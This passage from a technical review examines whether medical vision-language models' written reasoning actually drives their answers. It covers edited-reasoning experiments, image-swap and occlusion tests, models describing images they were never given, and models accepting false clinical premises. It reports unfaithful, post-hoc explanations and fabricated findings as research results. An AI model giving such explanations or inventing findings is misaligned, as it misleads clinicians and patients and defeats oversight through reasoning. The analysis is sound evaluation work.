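Bhowal and Mahanta returned each text to the model in two ways. In the evidence condition, they put the edited reasoning in a new prompt after the word "Evidence". They instructed the model to base its answer only on that text and to reply with one word, but they kept the image attached.

In the continuation condition, the researchers gave the model its original prompt again and put the edited reasoning where the model's own reply would go, followed by the marker that opens the answer. The model then produced only the answer. They did not tell the model who had written the reasoning.

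| Per cent | LLaVA-Med, evidence | LLaVA-Med, continuation | MedGemma, evidence | MedGemma, continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation Faithfulness Score | 33.3 | 73.5 | 55.9 | 61.6 |
| Decoupling rate | 63.7 | 23.8 | 44.1 | 38.4 |

In the continuation condition, LLaVA-Med appears to mostly follow its stated reasoning and to be more faithful than MedGemma. The evidence condition alone would lead to the opposite conclusion on both points. Of the 460 questions eligible in both conditions, LLaVA-Med gave the implied answer to 190 only in the continuation condition and to 7 only in the evidence condition.

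For MedGemma, the corresponding counts were 42 and 24 out of 364 (p = 0.036). Bhowal and Mahanta say that every effect they claim survives a correction for multiple comparisons, but this one would not survive a correction for even two, and they made more than two for each model. The effect of the delivery method is therefore well established for LLaVA-Med but doubtful for MedGemma.

The way language models produce text probably explains part of this result. Each word depends on the words before it, and ordinary writing seldom describes a normal heart and then immediately concludes that the heart is enlarged. When the edited reasoning comes directly before the answer, the model is therefore likely to give an answer consistent with it. In the evidence condition, the same text is in the user's message and the model starts a new reply, so it can treat the text as a claim that may be wrong.

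It seems more likely that LLaVA-Med handles the evidence-condition prompt badly and answers largely from the wording of the question than that it weighs such a claim against the image, as Bhowal and Mahanta suggest. When they replaced the image with a plain grey one, the share of LLaVA-Med's answers that changed in the evidence condition rose only from 36.3% to 38.7%. More than 60% of its answers stayed the same even though the image was blank and the model was instructed to use only the text. LLaVA-Med initially answered only 57.2% of the yes/no questions correctly, compared with 80.8% for MedGemma.

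The two conditions differ in their instructions as well as in the position of the text. The evidence prompt has an instruction to rely on the text, while the continuation prompt has one to rely on the image. The instructions alone should have given the text more influence as evidence, so position probably matters a good deal. But the 40-point gap for LLaVA-Med can't be attributed to position alone, and moving the text while keeping the instructions constant would have been more informative.

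Bhowal and Mahanta regard the evidence score as a lower bound on how much the reasoning influences the answer. That follows only if the continuation score is not too high. A general tendency to stay consistent with the preceding words would raise the continuation score, regardless of how much the reasoning influenced the model's original answer.

### Rewording, a grey image and the instruction to trust the text

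The table gives the percentage of eligible answers that changed from the baseline.

| What the model received | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded reasoning, as evidence | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Reworded reasoning, as continuation | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| Edited reasoning, as evidence | 36.3 | 55.9 |
| The same, with a grey image | 38.7 | 68.3 |
| The same, with the real image but no instruction to trust the text | 38.0 | 46.9 |
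| Edited reasoning, as continuation | 76.2 | 61.6 |

Rewording hardly mattered, so the models were responding to the changed clinical detail. This is the most convincing part of the study.

Replacing the real image with a grey one raised MedGemma's figure by 12.4 points, which means that the real image had kept some answers from changing to match the edited text. Yet nearly a third of MedGemma's answers did not change even with a grey image and an instruction to use only the text. Those answers cannot have come from the image, so either the model relied on the question or the edited text did not clearly imply the answer that GPT-4o-mini had recorded. A decoupled answer therefore does not necessarily come from the image.

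Removing the instruction to trust the text lowered MedGemma's rate of changed answers by 9 points, so about a sixth of its changed answers depended on that instruction. LLaVA-Med's rate did not change significantly. Bhowal and Mahanta conclude that LLaVA-Med was following the text's content throughout and not deferring to whoever supplied it. But this control only detects deference caused by the instruction, and a model can defer to supplied text without being told to.

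A high CoT-Mediate score is not always good for patients. MedGemma answered 374 of the 521 questions correctly when given its own unedited reasoning. Editing one detail in that reasoning made 172 of those answers wrong and corrected 46 others, even though the model still had the real image. A radiologist who read a note describing a normal heart but saw an enlarged one on the film would disregard the note, and CoT-Mediate would score that radiologist as decoupled.

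### Four labels for the same text

Bhowal and Mahanta also ran a test without the instruction to trust the edited text. They kept the text identical, varied only the label in front of it, and measured the percentage of answers that changed.

| Label | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| "Your own earlier finding" | 18.4 | 45.9 |
| "Evidence" | 38.0 | 46.9 |
| "A senior radiologist's note" | 26.8 | 46.1 |
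| "A medical student's note" | 25.3 | 42.5 |

MedGemma gave slightly more weight to the senior radiologist than to the student. Fifteen answers changed only for the radiologist and one only for the student, so the preference is consistent but affects few cases. LLaVA-Med's answers did not differ significantly between the two.

LLaVA-Med changed its answers least often when the text was described as its own. Bhowal and Mahanta attribute all the variation in its results to this label, and compare the effect to self-checking. However, text labelled only "Evidence" also changed answers 11 percentage points more often than text labelled as a radiologist's note, so naming any source reduced the text's effect, for reasons the experiment doesn't show.

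LLaVA-Med gave the implied answer 16.0% of the time when the label described the text as its own, and 73.5% of the time in the continuation condition, where the text took the place of its own words. Telling a model that it wrote something is evidently a poor substitute for putting the text where the model's own words would go. Studies of closed models have to put the reasoning in the user's message, so they may understate its influence.

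### Left and right

The models followed some kinds of edits much more than others. The table shows the Mediation Faithfulness Score, as a percentage, for five kinds of detail.

| Detail edited | LLaVA-Med, evidence | LLaVA-Med, continuation | MedGemma, evidence | MedGemma, continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence or absence | 42.4 | 86.0 | 71.9 | 74.3 |
| Size | 17.5 | 72.5 | 44.8 | 63.5 |
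| Location | 28.6 | 54.5 | 47.2 | 42.1 |
| Density | 23.5 | 47.1 | 36.7 | 38.5 |
| Left or right | 3.4 | 17.2 | 26.3 | 47.4 |

Swapping left and right had the least effect in three of the four columns. Bhowal and Mahanta say it had the least effect in all four, but MedGemma followed location and density edits even less when it continued from the edited text. The counts are small, with LLaVA-Med following one of 29 left-right edits when given the edited text as evidence and five of 29 when it continued from that text.

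Side errors can lead to surgery on the wrong side of the body, so this weakness matters, but its cause is unclear. Changing "there is a mass" to "there is no mass" almost gives the model the answer to a yes/no question. When the edit moves the mass to the other side, the model has to compare the side in the text with the side in the question, which a small model may fail to do. Bhowal and Mahanta suspect the cause is how the models represent left and right internally.

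Other research has found that some models confuse left and right in the images themselves. *Your other Left!* (2025) reports that vision-language models fail to identify relative positions in medical images. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026) had models mark structures such as the left kidney and counted how often the mark fell in the wrong half of the image. GPT-5.1 and GLM-4V-Plus made this mistake on about three quarters of the questions, while GPT-5.5 never did, so the mistake is not inevitable for this type of model. Marking a kidney depends on reading the image, whereas in CoT-Mediate the side was written in the text, so a model could pass one test and fail the other.

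The mix of edits also affects the overall scores. Edits of presence or absence made up about 60% of LLaVA-Med's eligible questions in the continuation condition and 42% of MedGemma's. Much of LLaVA-Med's overall score of 73.5% comes from these edits, which come closest to stating the answer.

### Mediation has two links

Zaman and Srivastava's mediation analysis treated the written reasoning as a mediator, something through which a cause produces its effect. The survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a simpler example, in which a sailor's food affects his risk of scurvy through the vitamin C it provides.

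*Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) had earlier measured direct and indirect effects by changing the question itself. For example, one question asked whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and the researchers replaced Vulcan with Neptune. They obtained reasoning for both versions and could then pair each question with the other's reasoning. GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when given the altered reasoning.

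When a model reads an X-ray, its reasoning mediates between the image and the answer only if the image determines the reasoning and the reasoning determines the answer. CoT-Mediate tests only the second link, because it keeps the image the same and has another model rewrite the reasoning. This is like giving the sailor in the scurvy example vitamin C tablets. His recovery would suggest that vitamin C treats scurvy, but not that his food contained any.

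Bhowal and Mahanta built a check in which a separate model would judge whether the image supported the original reasoning, but they did not run it for this study. The check could show that the reasoning was correct, but not that the model had obtained it from the image. To test whether it had, researchers would need to edit the image, as *Counterfactual Tests* did with ordinary photographs.

Evidence from written questions suggests that a model's reasoning often depends only weakly on its input. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), Xu, Gao and colleagues changed clinical details in exam questions, such as replacing "acute" mountain sickness with "chronic". Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute form and chose the same drug. Across 11 open models, the reasoning mentioned the new detail in only 10.5% of cases. A model can use a detail without mentioning it, so this figure probably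 understates the link somewhat.

With images, a model's text can also contradict information inside the model. Kale and Bajwa examined two models, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, that answered "no" to every pneumothorax question and wrote fluent explanations denying the signs of a collapsed lung. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal values, could still detect pneumothorax from those values. If someone edited one of those explanations to affirm the collapsed lung and the answer changed to match, the model would get a good mediation score, even though its original explanation poorly reflected what it had encoded.

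### Whether the model needed its original reasoning

One version of the invented pneumothorax model answers "yes" as soon as it detects the chest drain. When asked to reason first, it writes that a pleural line is visible and again answers "yes". If an experimenter changes the sentence to deny the pleural line, the model follows the text and answers "no". CoT-Mediate counts that as faithful mediation, even though the model would have given its original answer without writing anything.

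The published figures suggest that editing the reasoning often changes an answer that the model also gives without any reasoning. Bhowal and Mahanta also asked each question with the image but no reasoning. In the evidence condition, MedGemma's answer then differed from its baseline on 18.0% of the eligible questions, while the edited text produced the implied answer on 55.9%. Even if the edit worked on all of the 18.0%, that leaves 37.9% in which it changed an answer that MedGemma also gave without reasoning. These make up at least two thirds of MedGemma's "faithful" cases in that condition. The same calculation for LLaVA-Med (33.3% minus 10.5%) also gives about two thirds.

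This means that the effect of a false sentence is a bad estimate of the effect of the true sentence it replaced. It doesn't prove that the original reasoning had no influence, because the reasoning and the image may each have been enough to produce the answer. It also doesn't show that the image determined these answers, since *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models often stayed accurate after the image was removed.

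When MedGemma was given its own unedited reasoning as evidence, its accuracy fell from 80.8% to 71.8%, although neither the image nor the reasoning had changed. Sixty-one correct answers became wrong and 14 wrong ones became correct. The numbers of eligible questions imply that its baseline answers differed between the evidence and continuation conditions on 66 of the 521 questions. This is another reason to doubt that the reasoning alone determined the answers, since changing the prompt around it should then have made little difference.

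Bhowal and Mahanta's experiments support the claim that changing a finding in the model's reasoning would often change its answer. This is useful to a hospital because it means an error in the reasoning is likely to reach the diagnosis. The claim is narrower than their own conclusion, which is that when the score is high, an auditor who reads the reasoning is reading what produced the answer.

### When the model can keep reasoning

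Xu and colleagues also edited the models' reasoning, and their results look like the opposite of CoT-Mediate's. They cut the reasoning short, deleted a step, swapped a key word, inserted filler or changed the order. For 11 of 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, average accuracy changed by at most 1.6 points. They call such reasoning decorative, meaning that it does not drive the answer.

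In the study by Xu and colleagues, the models could keep writing after the edit and still had the full question, so they could solve it again. In CoT-Mediate, the model has to answer immediately. Most of the edits by Xu and colleagues also did not point to a specific alternative answer, and average accuracy may not show changes that cancel out. The two studies are therefore compatible, because a model may follow a false statement when it must answer immediately but recover from a damaged explanation when it can keep writing.

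*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of an inserted sentence also depends on its source. Sentences that the model would not have written at that point had small, unstable effects on its decisions, and the models tended to ignore or overwrite them as they went on. Sentences with the same meaning that the researchers obtained by letting the model write many alternatives had larger and more reliable effects. GPT-4o-mini's edits are of the first kind, so CoT-Mediate might have understated the influence of the text on a model that was free to continue.

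### Contextual and parametric faithfulness

Every experiment that edits reasoning in the prompt measures contextual faithfulness, which is whether the answer depends on the reasoning text the model is given. *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from parametric faithfulness, which is whether the text matches the knowledge in the model's parameters, or weights, that the model uses to answer.

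Whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning is a separate question from whether that reasoning describes the knowledge the model uses. If an experimenter deletes a sentence from the reasoning, the model may still retrieve the same fact from its weights, so reasoning that describes its knowledge accurately can look irrelevant. If the experimenter inserts a mistake, the model may follow it instead of using the knowledge it otherwise would have, so the reasoning can look more important than it was. Tutek and colleagues argue that no edit to the text can rule out these possibilities, and that experimenters have to change the weights.

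The researchers have a model answer a question without reasoning and, separately, write out its reasoning. For each step of that reasoning, they briefly retrain a copy of the model until the step becomes less probable, which is known as unlearning. The copy then answers the question again without reasoning. They also check that the copy still gives the same answers to other questions from the same collection, to make sure the retraining has not damaged it generally. If its answer to the original question changes, the original model was probably using the content of that step.

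If the answer stays the same, the unlearning may have missed the relevant knowledge, the model may have had another valid route to the answer, or the reasoning may have been unfaithful. The test therefore gives a lower bound on faithfulness. People also did not find the steps that mattered most particularly plausible, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to judge explanations by reading them.

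Tutek and colleagues tested four small text models on general questions. Bhowal and Mahanta state that their audit covers only contextual faithfulness. Some evidence suggests the distinction matters for MedGemma, which is based on Google's Gemma 3. Zaman and Srivastava applied both kinds of test to gemma-3-4b-it, using reasoning that did not mention a planted hint. Its answers depended more on the text, and less on the knowledge that unlearning removed, than those of two Llama models. MedGemma has since had medical training, so this result is only suggestive.

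Contextual and parametric faithfulness tend to go together. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small text models to do better on one test of faithfulness and then ran the others. Training on a contextual test, which edits the reasoning text, improved the parametric score in 40 of 48 settings, but improved the score on another contextual test in only 96 of 144. Contextual tests evidently measure somewhat different things, so a Mediation Faithfulness Score should not be treated as a measure of faithfulness as a whole.

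### The quality of the edits and the choice of models

No clinician checked the edits or the answers they were supposed to imply. GPT-4o-mini wrote the edits, recorded the implied answers and reported how many details it had changed. Bhowal and Mahanta point out that GPT-4o-mini's mistakes would affect both conditions alike and largely cancel out in the difference between their scores. The mistakes would still affect each score, though. If GPT-4o-mini moved a mass to the other side when the question asked only whether there was a mass, and recorded "no" as the implied answer, a model that correctly kept answering "yes" would count as decoupled.

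One of the quality rules also discouraged the minimal edits that the prompt specified. It rejected an edit if the number of words shared with the original, divided by the number of distinct words across the two versions, was 0.75 or more. Replacing one word in a sentence of ten different words leaves nine shared words out of eleven, or 0.82, so the rule would reject that edit. After three failed attempts, the program kept the least similar version anyway. The average overlap was 0.759 for LLaVA-Med and 0.860 for MedGemma, so at least 44% of MedGemma's edits broke the rule. Those may well have been the better edits, but the repeated attempts favoured larger rewrites that could have changed more than one detail.

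The reasoning was also very short, averaging 10.7 words for LLaVA-Med and 29.5 for MedGemma. A single sentence such as "the heart is enlarged" hardly differs from the answer, so a model needs to do little more than read it to follow it. The results may differ for longer reasoning. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models trained to reason at length became steadily more accurate on illustrated mathematics problems as they used more of their reasoning, while models trained only to follow instructions changed less.

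Bhowal and Mahanta ran LLaVA-Med with its weights compressed to 4-bit precision, which may have made it less capable. They did not test the newer MedGemma 1.5 or any larger model. It is technically possible to edit the reasoning of large open models too. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted text into the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, though without medical images.

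## Correct answers and fluent reasoning without the image

Editing a model's reasoning can show that the text affects the answer, but not that the text came from the image. One way to check is to ask the model about an image without attaching it. Any finding the model then describes must have come from somewhere else.

### Descriptions of absent images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images in 20 categories, some of them medical, without providing the images. They counted the replies that described visual details without expressing doubt or noting that the image was missing. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did this more than 60% of the time on average. Adding instructions common in benchmark testing raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

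They also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose medical images that were not provided, 200 times for each of five image types. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. The diseases included heart attacks and melanoma, so a patient whose skin photograph fails to upload could receive a cancer diagnosis.

The design is sound for this purpose because it uses no edited image that might confuse the model. The design doesn't show how often models invent findings when they have an image. But Asadi and colleagues noticed no difference between descriptions written without an image and ones based on real images, so a detailed description is poor evidence that a model used the image.

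*Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) reports similar behaviour in four models that answered Italian clinical questions. When a blank placeholder replaced the image in a question about a heart attack, several models described heart tracings that fitted various answer options. In other cases, a model gave the same answer for two different images and justified it with contradictory descriptions. This looks very much like post-hoc rationalisation, although the paper calls these patterns recurring without counting them.

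The cause may differ from case to case. *Mirage Probes* (2026) examined the internal values of two open models and found patterns that fit two explanations. Sometimes the model seems to behave as though it had seen visual content that its input doesn't support, and sometimes it seems to answer from the usual wording of such questions. Rewriting benchmark questions might help only with the second problem.

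### What accuracy without images can hide

Asadi and colleagues also ran four commercial models on six benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without the images. The models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average without them. That figure includes lucky guesses, which makes the problem look worse than it is. A model that answers 70% of evenly balanced yes/no questions correctly with the images, and guesses at random without them, still gets 50% right and so keeps 50/70, or 71%, of its accuracy.

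They also trained a small text-only model on the questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On questions held back from training, it beat all the commercial models they compared and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average, which is harder to explain by luck. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. The questions evidently contain strong clues to their answers, but this doesn't show that the commercial models relied on the same clues.

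A model can rely heavily on the image and still have similar accuracy without it. Suppose 100 chest X-rays include 32 with a pneumothorax, and two models answer "no" to every question when they have no image. Both score 68% without the images and 70% with them. With the images, Model A finds 20 of the 32 pneumothoraces and wrongly reports one on 18 of the 68 other films, for 20 + 50 = 70 correct answers. Model B reports only two pneumothoraces, both correctly, for 2 + 68 = 70.

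| Number of questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without the image | 50 | 68 |
| Right only with the image | 20 | 2 |
| Right only without the image | 18 | 0 |
| Wrong both times | 12 | 30 |

Subtracting the third row from the second gives the difference in accuracy, which is 2 points for both models. Yet the image changed 38 of Model A's answers and only 2 of Model B's. Researchers can see this only by comparing the answers question by question.

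Even then, the first row remains ambiguous. Model A answered "no" to those 50 questions both times. It may have used the image and detected nothing in the lungs, or "no" may be its default answer. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) raises the same problem with benchmarks that ask about absent findings, where a correct "no" does not show that the model used the image. A stronger test is to ask the same question about a film for which the correct answer is "yes".

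### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, ran this test on five open vision-language models using 2,548 yes/no questions. Most of the questions asked whether a named finding was present. For those questions, they replaced each film once with another patient's film that had the same label for the finding, and once with a film that had the opposite label. They then counted how many of the answers that had been correct on the original film changed.

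A model that uses the film should change its answer more often when the label changes. The key measure is therefore

label effect = % changed by opposite-label films − % changed by same-label films

The team added two language models that received only the question, and a simple classifier that received only the film, to show what language alone and vision alone can achieve. The table leaves out the weaker language model. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on "yes" and "no" questions, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

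| Per cent | Accuracy, all questions | Balanced accuracy, film needed | Changed, same label | Changed, opposite label | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8 | 63.4 | 22.3 | 53.6 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0 | 61.0 | 25.7 | 48.4 | 22.7 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2 | 57.4 | 23.9 | 53.5 | 29.6 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6 | 48.9 | 13.6 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
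| MedGemma-27B, question only | 55.3 | 53.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifier, film only | 72.2 | 66.0 | 17.7 | 59.5 | 41.8 |

(The classifier answered only the questions about named findings. Gemma's label effect is slightly smaller than the difference between its two rates because it declined some questions.)

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. Mistral changed some answers, but about as often when the label stayed the same as when it changed. The question-only model beat both of them, and its scores depended heavily on the mix of questions. It scored 91.8% on a set in which every finding was present, because it answered "yes" to 92.6% of questions about findings. It scored 46.4% on a more even mix.

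On the questions that required the film and that both models answered, Gemma's balanced accuracy was 10.4 points higher than the question-only model's. So the film helps, but not much. The film-only classifier did better than every vision-language model, though it had been trained on some of these films.

Lotfinia and colleagues stress that the models which use the film keep about half of their correct answers when the label is reversed. A model that examines the replacement film and misreads it will also repeat its old answer, so a repeated answer doesn't show that the model ignored the film. The label effect equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 100 on the replacement films. Qwen's balanced accuracy on the original films was 62.3% for these questions, so if it read the replacement films equally well, its label effect would be 2 × 62.3 − 100 = 24.6. The measured value was 22.7, which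 is about what one would expect from a model that consults every film but reads films badly.

The replacement films match only on the label for one finding. Films with the opposite label can also differ in whether they show a chest drain, so a model that detected only the drain would pass both this test and Kale and Bajwa's. Lotfinia and colleagues acknowledge that devices and other accompanying features may explain some of the changes.

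They also replaced the films with random noise or a photograph of a cat. The three vision-language models that used the film answered "no" every time they gave an answer about a finding, as the invented Model A does. Their accuracy in this condition was the share of questions whose correct answer was "no".

### Covering the evidence, for models and radiologists

Lotfinia and colleagues also tested 452 cases, each a film with one box drawn around the finding, by covering the box with a black rectangle. This changed 33.5% of MedGemma-1.5's correct answers, 29.8% of Gemma's and 17.5% of Qwen's. A rectangle of the same size elsewhere, usually at the mirror-image position, changed 15.3%, 9.6% and 13.5%, respectively. Covering the finding changed more answers in all three models, but for Qwen the difference was only 4 percentage points.

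These rates do not look low next to people's. When two radiologists read 100 of these cases with and without the box covered, one changed 38.4% of their correct answers and the other changed 13.3%. Both were looking at the films, and on a balanced set of 200 they scored 86% and 82%, while no system scored above 73%. Their answers often stayed the same partly because covering the box often left evidence visible. When two radiologists rated 120 of the boxes, one judged that 58 covered the main location of the finding and the other judged that 47 did. An unchanged answer after one region is covered is therefore weak evidence that a person or model ignored the image.

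Qwen's confidence did not show which answers depended on the box. It averaged 82.3% for correct answers that changed when the box was removed and 93.5% for those that stayed the same.

The final set of systems in the paper by Lotfinia and colleagues includes no closed model. An earlier version included GPT-5, which changed 24.5% of its correct answers when the box was covered, within the range of the open models. In that version, the question-only model scored 5.7 points below the best vision-language model. The gap was 14.1 points with a revised set of questions, which shows how much such comparisons depend on the questions.

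### A reward for changing the answer

*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* compares medical with general-purpose benchmarks. The researchers tested four small models (Qwen2.5-VL in two sizes and two versions of MedVLThinker) on ten benchmarks, replacing each image with a very similar one that had a different recorded answer. The swap lowered accuracy by at most 6.5 points on the medical benchmarks and by 48 to 61 points on the general-purpose ones.

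Much of this contrast may come from the benchmarks. A model that answers 56% of medical questions correctly, many of them yes/no, has little accuracy to lose, whereas a model that reads numbers off charts well can lose nearly all of it. The replacement images may also contribute. As the paper describes it, the selection rule requires the two images to have different recorded answers, but those answers need not be to the same question. If one film's record says that a pneumothorax is present and the other's says that the heart is not enlarged, the answers differ, but both patients may have a pneumothorax. Similarity scores among the training pairs reached the maximum of 1.00, so some pairs may have been nearly identical. The original answer would then often still be correct after the swap, and the model would be right to repeat it.

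The researchers used such pairs to train a model called CORAL, starting from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its reward for each attempt was

reward = 1 if the answer is correct + 0.5 if the answer changes with the replacement image

A correct answer earns 1, or 1.5 if it changes. A wrong answer that changes still earns 0.5, because the bonus doesn't depend on whether the new answer is right. When the two images have the same correct answer, the bonus encourages a mistake.

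The team tested CORAL on 400 questions from four medical benchmarks. In one condition, they cut each image into patches and shuffled them.

| Per cent of questions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | CORAL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with the real image | 56.5 | 63.3 |
| Correct with the shuffled image | 43.8 | 46.8 |
| Correct with no image | 34.5 | 50.8 |
| Same answer for real and shuffled images | 51.8 | 69.8 |
| Correct only with the shuffled image | 14.0 | 6.0 |

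The paper treats two improvements as established: the higher accuracy with real images and the fall in the last row, which measures cases where the real image seems to have misled the model. But CORAL also gave the same answer more often when the image was shuffled, which is the opposite of what the training was meant to achieve. The published figures imply that the real image turned a wrong answer into a right one on 26.8% of questions before training and 22.5% afterwards. Both helpful and harmful changes to the answers therefore became less common after training, and the harmful ones fell more.

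Accuracy without an image rose by 16.3 points, more than twice the gain with real images. CORAL probably learned, in part, to answer from the question or to give a short reply instead of declining.

The researchers disclose most of the paper's limits. They used only 100 questions per benchmark, CORAL's training drew on three of the four benchmarks, and all the models belong to one family. They report the unchanged answers as an unfavourable result and call the method incomplete. CORAL also answers without written reasoning, so its results provide no evidence about explanations.

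One of the paper's measures is defined as the share of questions answered correctly with the image and wrongly without it. For all four models in the table, the reported value equals the difference in accuracy with and without the image, such as 56.5 − 34.5 = 22.0 for Qwen. The two would match only if no model answered any question correctly without the image and wrongly with it. Since some answers were correct only with a shuffled image, the table more likely gives the net difference, which lacks the question-by-question information needed to tell the invented Models A and B apart.

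### When the model should decline

If the image doesn't support any answer, a safe model should say so. *MedVIGIL* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 300 cases that radiologists prepared from public collections. Each case has an intact image and question, along with altered versions. Some reword or negate the question, some grey out part of the image, and some add a false premise. To give an invented example, a question could ask how large the left pneumothorax is when the film shows none. The model chooses one of five options, and in this example the correct one rejects the premise.

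The paper calls any other choice on a false-premise question a silent failure. These results are for eight of the 16 models and for a radiologist who had not helped build the test.

| Per cent | Correct on intact questions | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 95.3 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.7 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.0 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.0 | 28.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.0 | 36.8 |
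| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.0 | 37.2 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 43.3 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4o | 59.3 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.3 | 62.8 |

GPT-5.5 was more accurate than GPT-5.4 but accepted more false premises. The models also often failed on the highest-risk false premises, where a mistake could do the most harm. Even Claude Opus 4.7 failed on 28.4% of these.

Simple rewording made little difference, but negating the question sharply lowered the two medical models' scores. HuatuoGPT-Vision fell from 55.3% to 26.2%, and LLaVA-Med from 43.3% to 15.6%. A model that gives the same answer to "Is there an effusion?" and "Is there no effusion?" gets one of the two questions wrong.

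The silent-failure rate doesn't cover the greyed-out images. For those, Jiang and colleagues take accuracy when only the relevant region is visible, subtract accuracy when that region is hidden, and treat a large difference as a sign of grounding. But the correct choice when the region is hidden is to decline, so a model that declines properly gets a low score. The radiologist scored 4.5 points and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 49.5. Because accuracy can't exceed 100%, Gemini must have failed to decline on at least 49.5% of the images where the region was hidden, although it was one of the two safest models on false premises.

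The models returned only a letter, so these rates measure unsafe choices, not fluent explanations. Listing a refusal among the options probably made refusing easier. When Jiang and colleagues removed the image, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 65.9% to 9.1%. Guessing among five options would give 20%, so the model was probably choosing the refusal, which counts as wrong on an intact question. Asadi and colleagues offered no refusal option, which may partly explain why their models described so many absent images.

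### Unfaithful citations and honest misreadings

Most of these experiments tested answers without explanations. Zafar and colleagues examined both in the MedVLThinker model trained on image questions. The model made claims about what the image showed in 70% of its responses. In about 61% of the responses with such claims, the answer stayed the same whatever image the model received. Some of these answers may still have been based on the image, because a model that correctly finds no pneumothorax on the real film will probably also answer "no" when given a blank one. The rate therefore overstates how often the model did not use the image, by an unknown amount.

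A fairer test is to remove the finding that the explanation cites and check whether the answer and the text change. On the invented pneumothorax film, erasing the pleural line at the left apex did not change the model's answer. If the model also still cites the line after a clean erasure, the citation is unfaithful, because the line neither determined the answer nor led the model to mention it.

If the answer stays the same but the sentence about the line disappears, the model did detect the line. It may have had other evidence that was enough for its answer, such as a drain, so the explanation was incomplete at best.

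A model that misreads an image behaves differently from one that answers without using it. A skin fold on an X-ray can look like a pleural line. If a model mistakes one for the other, its answer and explanation are both wrong about the patient. But erasing the fold from the image removes both the diagnosis and the cited line, because the fold caused them. The explanation correctly locates the evidence the model used but misidentifies it.

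A radiologist can catch this error by looking at the left apex, because the explanation points to the fold. A radiologist who checks the unfaithful citation may find a real pleural line at the cited location and still not learn that the drain determined the answer.

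## Explanations of heart, lung and cough sounds

A radiologist can check a cited finding by looking at that part of the film, but evidence in a sound is harder to check because it may last only a few thousandths of a second. Auscultation, or judging heart and lung sounds through a stethoscope, takes doctors years of practice. AI systems for auscultation explain their answers either in sentences or by marking a picture of the sound.

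### Spectrograms and the cues in them

The usual picture is a spectrogram. A program divides the recording into short overlapping windows and computes how strong each frequency is in each window. Every window becomes one column of an image, with time running from left to right, frequency from bottom to top, and brighter points for stronger sound. The brightness at window m and frequency k is

S(m, k) = | Σ_n x(n) · w(n − mH) · e^(−2πikn/N) |

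x(n) is sample n of the recording, the function w is zero outside the window, H is the number of samples between the starts of consecutive windows, and N sets how finely the program divides the frequencies. The last factor is a wave of frequency k, and the sum is large when the sound in the window contains that wave.

Longer windows separate similar pitches better but blur the timing. Fine crackles in the lungs last less than 5 milliseconds and coarse ones more than 10, so with a 25-millisecond window both may appear as nearly the same narrow stripe.

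*MedMosaic* (Rajgarhia, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) describes crackles as brief, explosive sounds that cover many frequencies at once, so they appear as thin vertical lines on a spectrogram. A wheeze is a sustained note within a narrow range of frequencies, so it appears as a horizontal line. A murmur is a longer sound between the normal heart sounds, and its timing matters as much as its presence.

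A healthy heartbeat has two sounds, the "lub" (S1) when the mitral valve closes and the "dub" (S2) when the aortic valve closes. The heart pumps blood out between S1 and S2 (systole) and refills between S2 and the next S1 (diastole). Lim, Cahaly and colleagues (2023) describe the typical murmurs of four valve diseases in *Diagrammatization*.

| Disease | Fault in the valve | Timing | Loudness of the murmur |
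|---|---|---|---|
| Aortic stenosis | The aortic valve is stiff and narrow | Systole | Rises, then falls |
| Mitral regurgitation | The mitral valve doesn't close fully | Systole | Steady |
| Mitral valve prolapse | The mitral valve gives way after closing | Systole | A click, often followed by a steady murmur |
| Mitral stenosis | The mitral valve is narrow | Diastole | A click, a fall, a low rumble, then a rise |

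An explanation that cites only "a murmur" therefore leaves out most of what separates these diseases.

### Explanations written without the recording

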